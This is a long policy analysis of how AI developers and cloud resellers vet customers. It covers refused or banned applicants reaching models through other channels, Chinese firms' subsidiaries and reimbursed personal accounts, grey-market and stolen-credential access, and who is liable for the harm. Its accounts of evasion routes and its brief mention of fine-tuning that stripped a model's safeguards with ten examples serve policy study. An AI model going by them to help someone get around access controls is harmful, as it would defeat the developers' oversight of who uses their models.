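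An earlier report supports WIRED's chronology. The Intercept's 2024 article *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* puts Microsoft's first sales of GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, about seven months before OpenAI dropped the ban. The article doesn't show how those customers used the model, and some may have used it for office work.

No one seems to have lost access over this. OpenAI changed its policy and later signed its own contracts with the Pentagon, including one worth up to $200 million. Even after the ban ended, it distanced itself from Microsoft's sales. In September 2024, US Africa Command, which runs American military operations in Africa, described OpenAI's tools as essential in a document justifying a purchase from Microsoft. OpenAI told The Intercept that it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft.

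Better vetting would have made no difference in Hong Kong or at the Pentagon. Microsoft could easily have found out who these customers were, and its rules allowed it to serve them. A more careful identity check would only have confirmed, for example, that the customer was a bank in Hong Kong.

Developers' rules also differ, which matters to an applicant who would accept any strong model. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they were supplying Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales are legal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). Anthropic, by contrast, bans Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from using its models.

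Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* gives both companies' explanations. OpenAI doesn't allow access from inside China, but it lets certain Chinese-owned companies use its models in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. Google said its services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers. It added that geographical limits can't prevent distillation by themselves because sophisticated users can get round them.

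OpenAI had already acted against some of these customers in June, when it suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation and reported the matter to the US government. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* reports that OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the Financial Times contacted it. Anthropic would have refused these users at the outset because of who owned them, whereas OpenAI accepted them and later removed them for suspected misconduct.

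### The same rule, enforced differently

Amazon and Anthropic agreed in 2024 that nobody in China could use Claude, but Amazon's marketing there suggested otherwise. That May, the president of AWS Greater China told a conference in Shanghai that Bedrock offered leading models, "including prominent closed-source models such as Anthropic's Claude 3". Amazon's Chinese-language posts also named a Chinese gaming company as a client using Claude.

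When Reuters asked about this, an AWS spokesperson said that Anthropic's end-user licence applied to Bedrock customers and prohibited access from China through either Bedrock or Anthropic's own API. Amazon then added notes to dozens of posts saying that some services were not available in its China regions. It removed several others, including the one about the gaming company, without giving a reason. The company may have been a legitimate customer. According to Voice of America, Anthropic told Reuters that a Chinese company's subsidiary could use Claude if the subsidiary was in a supported region outside China.

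Anthropic ended that exception on 4 September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to organisations controlled by companies from places where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any entity that such companies own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly. A Singapore firm owned by a Dutch holding company that a Shenzhen company owns would therefore lose access.

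Anthropic gave two main reasons for blocking sales to Chinese firms and their subsidiaries abroad. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a foreign subsidiary may find such demands as hard to resist as its parent does. Subsidiaries could also use Claude to help build competing models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), no American AI company had restricted its sales in this way before, and an Anthropic executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

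It is less clear whether the rule binds Anthropic's resellers. The announcement covers Anthropic's terms of service and doesn't mention resellers. AWS's 2024 statement suggests that Bedrock customers are bound through the licence they accept, if that licence now includes the ownership rule. Microsoft tells customers that Anthropic's policy on supported regions "may apply" to Claude in Foundry. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a preview version in which the models run on Anthropic's infrastructure while Azure handles access and billing. Anthropic may therefore be better able to enforce its terms there than on Bedrock.

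The ownership rule therefore probably applies to most customers who get Claude from a reseller, but none of these statements commits the reseller to finding out who owns a customer. Amazon's form for new Claude users has no question about ownership. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore could answer every question truthfully, get access at once and break Anthropic's rule with its first request.

In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that some Chinese companies had got round the ban by using Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Ant Financial, the payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore business. The Financial Times found breaches of Anthropic's terms but not of American or Chinese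 law.

Anthropic replied that it prohibits access from China and said it was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including those incorporated elsewhere. It also said it was working with its partners to find and ban accounts that broke the rule. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the company acknowledged the ban was hard to enforce and announced new measures to close some gaps.

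The use of Claude through Azure is the closest of these cases to a reseller serving customers whom the developer had refused. But it isn't clear whether Anthropic had rejected these companies by name, whether Microsoft knew who owned them, or whether Microsoft closed their accounts afterwards. They may simply have been customers whom Anthropic's rule excluded but nobody had checked.

### Concealed identity

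A seller that intends to enforce a strict rule can still fail if it doesn't know who is using the model. The same Financial Times report said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had begun reimbursing engineers for personal Claude subscriptions. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* cites five ByteDance employees as the source for this and notes that the company itself doesn't arrange the access. To Anthropic, each subscriber would look like a private individual. Even a thorough check of ByteDance's ownership would not have caught these engineers, because ByteDance was not the customer.

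Anthropic has alleged a much larger case involving Alibaba. In June 2026 it told the US Congress that it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. That is roughly 1,150 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer, so someone reviewing the accounts one at a time could easily have missed the pattern. Alibaba had not commented on the accusation when Il Sole 24 Ore reported it.

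Other users get access by paying someone who already has it. *Free tokens for sale*, an August 2026 report by Okta, a company that sells log-in and identity software, describes a grey market where sellers offer access to Claude and other models at 70% to 90% below the official subscription price. Some buyers want the discount, and others live where the developer doesn't sell or prefer not to give their names. The buyer sends requests to the seller, who passes them on through accounts the seller controls, so the developer or cloud company sees only those accounts.

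Okta found advertisements for more than half a dozen such services and believes there are many more. Two of them were small businesses, judging by user numbers they had accidentally exposed. One had 872 active users and the other had fewer than 1,000.

Both services claimed to depend on free credit from larger companies. The first said it used the $100 that Amazon gives new customers, who can spend it on Bedrock. Okta thinks the accounts probably came from fraudulent sign-ups. The second claimed to use credit meant for start-ups. An example answer in its documentation contained a sign that it had come from Google's cloud platform, but Okta didn't find that sign when it tested the service, so the evidence about Google is weaker.

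Okta told Anthropic, Amazon and Google what it had found, but it doesn't report what the cloud companies did. It also notified Cloudflare, whose network the first service used. Cloudflare put a warning in front of one of that service's sites but declined to act against another. Okta sells tools for preventing fraudulent sign-ups, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, though the user numbers it published are modest.

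Some sellers use stolen accounts instead. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a follow-up from Okta, describes an organisation that ran up a bill of nearly $1 million before it discovered the fraud. Kirk's team also examined stolen data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of working log-in credentials for technology and AI companies. In these cases the developer or cloud reseller may have vetted its customer well, because the customer is honest and a stranger is using the account. Kirk adds that if the stranger uses the model to commit another crime, investigators will find that crime much harder to trace.

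Buying access on the grey market carries risks. The operator can read every request and may keep or sell what it reads. It may also deliver a cheaper model than the one it advertised, and the buyer may not notice. Someone planning a serious crime might reasonably prefer their own account, but a user who only wants Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it may tolerate these risks.

### The chance of getting in somewhere

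These cases show how applicants have got past a refusal, but not how often a determined applicant would succeed. A simple calculation shows how the chance of success depends on the number of channels. It applies to channels whose rules exclude the applicant but whose vetting sometimes fails. If a channel's rules allow the applicant in, as Microsoft's did in Hong Kong, there is no error to estimate and the chance of success there is close to 100%.

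Suppose that channel *i* wrongly admits a malicious applicant with probability *m_i*. It then catches the applicant with probability 1 − *m_i*. If the channels make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them catch the applicant is the product of these figures. The chance of getting in somewhere is whatever remains:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − *m_i*)

If four channels each wrongly admit 10% of malicious applicants, the chance that all four refuse a given applicant is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Each channel can truthfully report that it stops nine out of ten, yet about 34% of the malicious applicants who try all four get access to the model. The 10% is illustrative, and the true figure could be far higher or lower.

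Independence is a strong assumption. A forged passport good enough to deceive one company would probably deceive another, and a front company with a real office and real accounts might get past everyone. So suppose instead that 5% of malicious applicants can fool every channel, and that the channels judge the remaining 95% independently. To keep each channel's overall error rate at 10%, the error rate *q* for this second group has to satisfy

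0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10

which gives *q* ≈ 5.3%. The chance of getting in through at least one of four channels is then

0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − (1 − *q*)⁴) ≈ 0.23

or about 23%. At the other extreme, all the channels might make identical errors. An applicant who failed at the first would then fail everywhere, and the chance would stay at 10% however many channels there were.

| Channels tried | Independent errors | 5% fool everyone, the rest independent | Identical errors |
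|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 23% | 10% |

The truth is probably somewhere between the first and last columns. The channels check different things, which makes their decisions more independent and gives an applicant who fails at one a fair chance of passing at another. But they all have the same gap in checking ownership, which a well-made front company could use to get past all of them.

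The table also gives every channel the same error rate, which is unlikely. Suppose three channels wrongly admit 10% of malicious applicants and the fourth admits 50%. If errors are independent, a malicious applicant who tries all four has a 64% chance of being admitted by at least one. Halving the error rates of the three careful channels to 5% would lower that chance only to 57%, while reducing the fourth channel's rate to 10% would lower it to 34%. The overall chance can never be lower than the error rate of the laxest channel, so a developer that spends heavily on its own vetting may gain very little if one of its resellers doesn't.

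Having several channels also protects honest applicants. If four channels each wrongly refuse 10% of honest applicants and their errors are independent, all four will refuse only one in 10,000, compared with one in ten if their errors are identical. The applicant who blamed OpenAI's software for misreading the language of a document could try Microsoft. Anything that makes the channels' decisions more alike, such as a shared denial list, makes it harder for a malicious applicant to get access, but also harder for an honest one to get past a wrongful refusal.

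### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that a refused applicant tries every other channel, but many won't. If half give up after each refusal, the 34% falls to about 17%.

How many refused customers try again depends on how difficult it is to apply again. Moving from OpenAI to Azure took little engineering, and Microsoft published instructions in 2024. Automated sign-ups take almost no effort. Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts at an AI video company that offered free trials. They came from 251 internet addresses, an average of over 400 per address. (Okta's first report gives the period as three years and Kirk gives it as one month, so the rate is uncertain.) A check should deter more people if each attempt uses up something scarce. OpenAI lets one person verify only one organisation, so a second attempt requires another willing person with a valid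 ID.

The formula also counts only one attempt per channel. Someone who can apply repeatedly under different names has more chances than the table accounts for, and may learn from each refusal what to change.

A seller can also monitor customers after admitting them and close their accounts. Suppose each of the four channels stops half of the malicious customers it admits before they do any harm, and those customers then try the remaining channels. Each channel's effective error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance of doing harm through at least one of them falls from 34% to about 19%. OpenAI, for example, acted after admission when it suspended Alibaba-affiliated users, though the suspected distillation had already begun.

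Monitoring depends on seeing enough of the traffic. Anthropic can't monitor Bedrock customers' requests, and when a customer splits its work between two clouds, each cloud sees only part of the work. A grey-market seller mixes many people's requests in the same accounts. If the cloud company closes one of these accounts for one person's misuse, that person may return the next day through another account.

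An applicant refused by every channel can use an open-weight model instead. The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI as China closes gap* (2026) reported in July that the Chinese start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot AI had released models to rival those of American labs, and attributed China's rapid progress partly to its embrace of open source.

For ordinary use, an applicant refused in every channel could still turn to open-weight models. They would lose only whatever lead the closed models still have, though running a very large model would require expensive hardware or another company willing to host it. That lead could matter a great deal just after a closed model gains a dangerous new ability, but it matters much less for abilities that open-weight models already have.

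For fine-tuning, a refusal may be even less effective. Most of the closed models that customers can still fine-tune are old. If OpenAI and Microsoft both refused to let an applicant fine-tune GPT-4.1, the applicant could download a much stronger open-weight model and train it on the same file. Nobody would screen the data, test the result for harmful answers or keep a record of the job. Gemini 3.8 Flash is more recent, so a refusal from Google might limit the applicant more.

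Open-weight models are evidently not yet a full substitute for Claude. Anthropic believes Alibaba, which develops its own models, created 25,000 accounts to use Claude. ByteDance's engineers signed up for it despite the ban, and grey-market customers pay strangers for access in cryptocurrency. All of them could have downloaded a capable Chinese model for free, so they presumably thought Claude was enough better to justify the effort.

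## Who is accountable when a refused applicant is admitted elsewhere

Suppose in September 2026 a firm applies to OpenAI for organisation verification. OpenAI's risk screening links the firm's director to an earlier fraud, and OpenAI refuses the firm without saying why. The firm opens an Azure subscription instead. Microsoft doesn't know about the refusal and lets the firm fine-tune GPT-4.1 on Foundry. The training file holds 5,000 deceptive emails, none of them violent, sexual or hateful, so the job passes Microsoft's published checks. In December, a hospital employee opens an email that the tuned model wrote. Criminals lock the hospital's records, and the hospital has to cancel a week of operations.

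The case is invented, but under Microsoft's June schedule a new customer could still have started fine-tuning GPT-4.1 that September. The firm is clearly responsible for what it did. If it has vanished or has no money, the hospital will try to hold OpenAI and Microsoft responsible. OpenAI had a reason to distrust the firm and refused to deal with it, while Microsoft accepted it without knowing of any particular problem.

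### What the contracts settle

The firm's contract for GPT-4.1 is with Microsoft. Microsoft says that a customer's Azure subscription terms govern the models it sells, and that customers may use those models in any way its Product Terms and Code of Conduct allow. OpenAI's usage policies may forbid a use that Microsoft's terms permit, as they did when the Pentagon reportedly tried OpenAI's models through Azure. Since June 2026, Microsoft has applied its code of conduct to every model customers deploy through Foundry, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert.

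Sending fraudulent email breaks Microsoft's rules as well as OpenAI's, so Microsoft could suspend the firm and treat it as in breach of contract. OpenAI would have to ask Microsoft to act, because it has no contract with the firm for its use of Azure.

Other channels divide these powers differently. The table compares five of them using the sellers' public terms. These include AWS's Service Terms, the licences collected in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*.

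| Channel | Whose rules the customer accepts | What the developer can learn | Who can suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Foundry | Microsoft's | No requests, answers or training data | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | OpenAI's and AWS's | Usage information; content only if the customer opts in | AWS, at least |
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic's and AWS's | Usage information, without content | AWS or Anthropic |
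| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic's and AWS's | Everything the customer sends | Anthropic or AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Anthropic's and Google's | Nothing inside the customer's cloud account | Google or Anthropic |

Anthropic has strong rights over Claude customers on Bedrock, because it is legally the seller there. Its licence, dated August 2025, binds these customers to its usage policy and its policy on supported regions. Anthropic can ask a customer to verify its identity and its use of the model. It can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rules, and end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. If Anthropic had refused the firm and then noticed it on Bedrock, it could have removed the firm.

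But Anthropic might never have noticed. AWS's terms allow it to give a developer information about a customer's use of the developer's model, as long as it leaves out the customer's content. AWS doesn't promise to do so, and its terms leave open whether the information includes the customer's name. Mistral, a French developer, has a more specific Bedrock licence, which allows it to receive account and usage information for business analytics and support. Mistral might therefore recognise a firm it had refused, although the licence doesn't list vetting as a purpose.

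Developers know even less about fine-tuned models. AWS gives the original developer no access to a model that a customer customises on Bedrock. AWS itself looks at a customised model only when it must do so to run the service or comply with the law. If the firm had tuned a model on Bedrock, the original developer could have examined that model after the attack only with help from the firm or, if the law required it, from AWS.

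For a few months in 2026, Anthropic could see more of what some Bedrock customers were doing. In June, InfoQ (2026) reported that using Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock gave Anthropic access to customers' requests and answers, and that people could review flagged material. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, complained that this destroyed Bedrock's value as a neutral intermediary between companies and model providers. On 2 September, AWS edited its terms to remove a sentence about transferring content to Anthropic, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated log of such edits.

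By October, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS was keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, with an exemption for certain large customers until the end of the year. AWS staff could review what its software flagged, but AWS did not share the retained material with developers. Customers who want privacy from the developer had apparently regained it, but Anthropic again depends on AWS to notice misuse.

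The arrangement for OpenAI's models on Bedrock is similar but lighter. AWS keeps only the traffic its software flags. *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna on Amazon Bedrock*, a post by OpenAI and AWS staff, explains that OpenAI's terms apply to these models and that OpenAI receives retained material only if the customer opts in. A firm that OpenAI had already refused would be unlikely to opt in. If AWS suspects a violation, it can email the customer to ask about the activity and suspend the customer if it gets no answer.

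Claude Platform on AWS is the exception, because AWS may tell Anthropic about a customer's use of the platform, and Anthropic may share account and usage information with AWS. This might let Anthropic tell AWS that it had closed a customer's account, though the clause allowing this sharing doesn't require it to. Anthropic requires Google Cloud's customers to follow both its own policies and Google Cloud's, and Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes Google enforcing its policies.

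### Who pays under the contracts

Many of these agreements contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses when someone else sues. They mostly protect sellers from their customers' misconduct. Anthropic's Bedrock licence requires a customer to defend Anthropic against claims arising from breaches of the usage policy. The licence normally caps each side's liability to the other at the fees for the previous 12 months, but the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. Google Cloud's agreement for public-sector customers also requires the customer to cover Google for use that breaches its acceptable use policy. On Foundry, Microsoft passes on a requirement that customers who use Meta's Llama models indemnify Meta.

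Mistral's licence requires the customer to cover Mistral's losses from any claim caused by a fine-tuned model, if the claim would not have arisen without the tuning. Mistral's own liability to the customer, apart from its indemnity for intellectual property, can't exceed €10,000 and may be much less. This seems a fair division of liability between Mistral and an honest customer who chose the training data, but it doesn't help the hospital, which never agreed to the licence.

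The sellers' promises to their customers are narrower. For example, AWS will defend users of its own Nova models against claims that the output infringes intellectual property, but not if the customer's fine-tuning caused the infringement. These promises don't cover a cancelled operation.

If the hospital sued a seller and won, the seller could try to recover the money from the firm, but would get nothing if the firm had no money. The public terms don't require OpenAI or Microsoft to compensate the other for admitting a bad customer or keeping quiet about one, though their private agreements may.

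AWS does have one rule that makes a connected company pay. Under AWS's terms, a main account with full control over the other accounts in its AWS organisation is jointly and severally liable for their actions, so AWS can pursue it for the whole amount. A parent company that fills in Anthropic's form once for all its subsidiaries therefore takes on some risk if a subsidiary misuses Claude, though here too it would owe the money to AWS.

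### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it and put it on the market under its own name. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

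These duties still apply when a reseller provides access. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat offering a model through a cloud service as one way of putting it on the market. For a model with systemic risk, OpenAI could not regard misuse on Azure as solely Microsoft's responsibility. But the Act doesn't require providers to vet customers. They must tell other companies about the model's abilities and limits, and need not say which customers they have refused.

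The reseller has fewer duties. The Act regulates distributors, but it defines a distributor as a company that makes an AI *system* available, and it treats systems separately from general-purpose models. A cloud company that sells only access to another company's model probably falls outside the definition. Microsoft is itself the provider of the MAI models it trains, and it may have further duties when it builds a model into a finished product.

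The Act's deadlines also make it less useful in the hospital's case. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and both OpenAI and Microsoft may have retired it before these duties apply to it.

A customer who fine-tunes a model can become a provider too, but only after an enormous amount of training. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original model. Suppose that training a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is then 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for further training at

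C ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. If the firm's 5,000 emails average 400 tokens and the service goes through them three times, *D* is 6 million. For a model with 200 billion such parameters,

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10⁶) = 7.2 × 10¹⁸

The firm would have to do about 1.4 million times as much training to become a provider. OpenAI doesn't publish how much computing it uses. Under the guidelines, a customer who can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk uses one third of 10²⁵ instead, which is still more than 450,000 times the firm's total.

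The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of the danger. Researchers compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with only ten training examples. The threshold makes more sense as a way to spare ordinary businesses, such as the insurance company in Ghent, the paperwork required of a model developer. Even a customer who crosses it takes on duties only for the modification.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing customer vetting. The code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed it. Its safety chapter asks signatories to choose safeguards that suit how they release and distribute a model, such as limiting API access to vetted users. A developer that relied on this safeguard would struggle to defend it if a reseller admitted everyone.

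However, the code does not require the channels to make the same checks or honour each other's refusals. It also asks signatories to document a model's distribution channels and to look for serious incidents, partly by letting other companies and users report them. If the hospital's attackers had used a newer model, its developer might have had to report the attack to the EU's AI Office. The developer would first have to learn that its model wrote the email, and the reseller holds the records that could show this.

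The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026, but fines don't compensate victims. A revised EU directive on product liability may help some of them. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, so an injured patient might have a case where the hospital would not. The patient would have to show that the product was defective. A company that substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control counts as the manufacturer, so the patient's claim might be against the firm itself.

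### Duties in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

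Neither law would help the hospital much. California's definition of a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A week of cancelled operations at one hospital would probably fall short. Both laws target the company that trained the model, so they don't make Microsoft responsible for a customer who uses GPT-4.1. The firm wouldn't count as a developer either, since it used far too little computing in its own training. In California, only the Attorney General can seek the law's civil penalties.

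Sanctions law is much stricter, and it applies to both developers and resellers. American companies may not sell to people on the Treasury's main sanctions list, or to companies at least 50% owned by such people. The Treasury can impose civil penalties even on a seller that didn't know it was dealing with a sanctioned buyer. If a sanctioned person had owned the firm, Microsoft would have been liable for its own sale regardless of what OpenAI had told it.

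Sanctions law comes closest to requiring companies to report refusals. An American company that rejects a transaction because sanctions prohibit it generally has to tell the Treasury within ten business days. The Treasury doesn't have to pass that report to other sellers. A firm that OpenAI suspects of ordinary fraud wouldn't appear in such a report.

Export-control law prohibits American companies from going ahead with a deal they know will lead to a violation. The Commerce Department's guidance warns them not to ignore suspicious signs or avoid learning bad news. If OpenAI had told Microsoft that the firm was buying for a customer to whom export rules barred sales, Microsoft would have had to investigate or stop. A warning makes a reseller safer to deal with but also leaves it with less excuse, so resellers have some reason not to ask for one.

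### The proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (January 2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would have required much more than most channels now ask. Before opening an account, a company would have had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

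The proposal would also have covered ownership, which none of the four channels publicly describes checking. A customer would have had to name anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it. If five people each owned 20% of a firm, it could have left out any who lacked substantial control. A dishonest customer could have divided its shares to avoid naming some owners, but it would still have had to name whoever controlled it.

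The rule would have required American cloud companies to make sure that their foreign resellers ran similar checks, such as a local company reselling Azure in another country. Microsoft would not have counted as a "foreign reseller" of OpenAI's models, because it is American. The rule would also have covered services on which customers can run software of their choosing, which clearly includes Azure and AWS but may not include a developer's API that only answers requests. The cloud companies could therefore have ended up with stricter identity checks than the developers whose models they sold.

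If the firm in this example were American and had only American owners, the new checks would have stopped once Microsoft established this. If it were foreign, Microsoft would have learned the names of its main owners but not that OpenAI had refused it. The proposal generally barred cloud companies from sharing customer records. It made an exception for threat information, which they could, but didn't have to, exchange with other American cloud providers and relevant industry groups.

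The rule was still only a proposal in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. It rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the later one, on AI, in January 2025. The earlier one, a 2021 order on foreign use of American cloud services for cyberattacks, is the main basis for the identity checks, so the Commerce Department could probably revive them.

### The June 2026 order against two Claude models

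On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government with an export-control directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It disagreed that this justified a recall, because the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

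Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It had little choice at such short notice, because none of the channels' published admission steps would tell a seller the nationality of every person who uses a customer's account. An American bank with a verified account may have hundreds of foreign employees, and the seller can't tell who typed a given request.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a foreign employee or contractor might use Claude without logging in to it themselves, through an internal tool or an automated agent that sends it requests. The firm describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

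Anthropic was removing access for "all users", which should include those who came through a cloud company. Its Bedrock licence supports this reading, since it lets Anthropic end an agreement immediately when the law forbids it to supply the customer. It isn't clear whether the cloud companies received their own directives or how quickly they complied. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check whether any provider was still routing requests to the suspended models through managed services or secondary platforms, so it evidently thought some access might be left open by mistake.

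The government restored access on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The 19-day episode suggests that a developer can withdraw a model from everyone fairly quickly but has no good way to withdraw it from one group of people across every channel, as the hospital's case required.

### Whether anyone had to pass on the refusal

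Nothing in the public contracts or the EU and American laws described above required OpenAI to tell Microsoft that it had refused the firm, or required Microsoft to ask. A private agreement between the companies might impose such a duty, and a government could order disclosure in a particular investigation.

OpenAI and Microsoft both have reasons not to share information about refused applicants. OpenAI gains little by warning Microsoft and could face a complaint if the warning is wrong. Microsoft might lose a customer if it is warned, and would find it harder to claim later that it didn't know. Privacy and competition law may also restrict what the companies can share.

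This leaves the hospital with ordinary negligence law, which in the United States differs from state to state. The hospital would have to show that a company owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused the loss. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime. One exception, negligent entrustment, covers someone who hands over a dangerous thing to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. Here, OpenAI knew something about the applicant, but Microsoft provided the access. It is also uncertain whether courts would extend the doctrine from physical objects to a cloud service.

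The hospital might do better to argue that one of the companies skipped a cheap precaution. Judge Learned Hand gave the standard formula in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A party is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. Suppose one in 10,000 fine-tuning customers will cause $20 million of damage. The expected loss is $2,000 per customer. A $100 ownership check that stops a tenth of these customers saves $200 on average, so a careful seller would make it. Asking the developer whether it has refused the applicant might cost $5 and stop three tenths of them, which would save $600.

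These numbers are made up, and honest applicants whom the developer had wrongly refused would add to the cost of asking. Still, asking the other seller could easily be the cheapest precaution available. If Microsoft replied that nobody in the industry asks, that wouldn't be a complete defence. In 1932, in *The T.J. Hooper*, the same judge held tug owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, though few tug companies had adopted radios.

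### Who should answer for it

The case for holding the developer responsible is that it knows the model best. OpenAI decided what GPT-4.1 could do, tested it before release and chose to let Microsoft sell it. It could have required Microsoft, as a condition of that sale, to vet fine-tuning customers in a particular way. A developer that had to pay for harm in every sales channel would have good reason to insist on such conditions. EU and California law already puts most duties on the developer, and a regulator can more easily oversee a handful of developers than every company that resells their models.

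But OpenAI couldn't see the firm's training file on Azure, test the tuned model or close the account. Holding it accountable for a customer it correctly refused seems perverse, unless its fault was not telling others about the refusal. Developers might respond by selling only through channels they run themselves. That would make vetting more consistent, but it would hurt customers who need the privacy or convenience of their usual cloud.

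The reseller has the better information about what happened. Microsoft took the firm's money, held its account records, received the training file, ran the job and hosted the result. It could have asked who owned the firm and what the emails were for. It can also act fastest, because it can close the account on its own. I expect most people would blame Microsoft first, and with some reason, since it was the last company that could have stopped the firm.

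The problem is that Microsoft would have to pay because of something it didn't know and had no established way to find out. A search of company records might have shown nothing wrong with the director. If resellers had to pay whenever a customer did harm, they would probably turn away small and new companies, including the one in Ghent, because checking such a company costs more than it is likely to spend with them.

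Making both companies jointly and severally liable would suit the hospital best, because it could recover the full amount from either and leave them to settle their shares. It wouldn't first have to find out which company had failed, which is hard for an outsider when one has the record of the refusal and the other has the training file. Both companies would also have a reason to talk to each other.

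Shared responsibility, however, can lead each company to leave the vetting to the other. It also tends to make the richer company pay. Microsoft might pay for OpenAI's failure to disclose a refusal, or a small developer might be ruined by liability for a large cloud company's carelessness.

A narrower approach would divide accountability according to what each company knows. The developer would be responsible for the conditions it sets for its resellers, and for failing to pass on a serious, well-founded refusal. The reseller would be responsible for identifying its customers, screening their tuning jobs and acting on warnings. In the hospital's case, OpenAI would have to explain why it didn't warn Microsoft about the director, and Microsoft would have to explain why it accepted 5,000 deceptive emails as training data. This seems fairer than holding either company responsible for everything,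 but it works only if the developer has a lawful way to send the warning and the reseller can tell a refusal for suspected fraud from one for a blurred passport photo.

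## One check run by the developer for every channel

A developer that decides which customers to accept in every channel doesn't have to warn its resellers about anyone. If Microsoft had needed OpenAI's approval before tuning GPT-4.1 for a customer, the firm that attacked the hospital would have been refused on Azure too, and OpenAI would not have had to tell Microsoft about the director's past.

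Some developers already work this way for people who test and defend computer systems. These customers' requests are hard to judge from the text alone, because someone who asks for a program that exploits a flaw in a bank's website may work for the bank or may be trying to rob it. Developers therefore make their models refuse much of this work unless they know the customer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a programme that relaxes these restrictions for approved customers, and Anthropic's covers the most channels.

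### Applying to Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explained in July 2026 that the company blocks two kinds of security work on Claude. It blocks ransomware and mass data theft and grants no exemptions. It also blocks work that defenders have good reason to do, such as exploiting a flaw to prove it is real, but lifts that block for members of its Cyber Verification Program.

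The programme had a single level of access until October. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, it now has three tiers:

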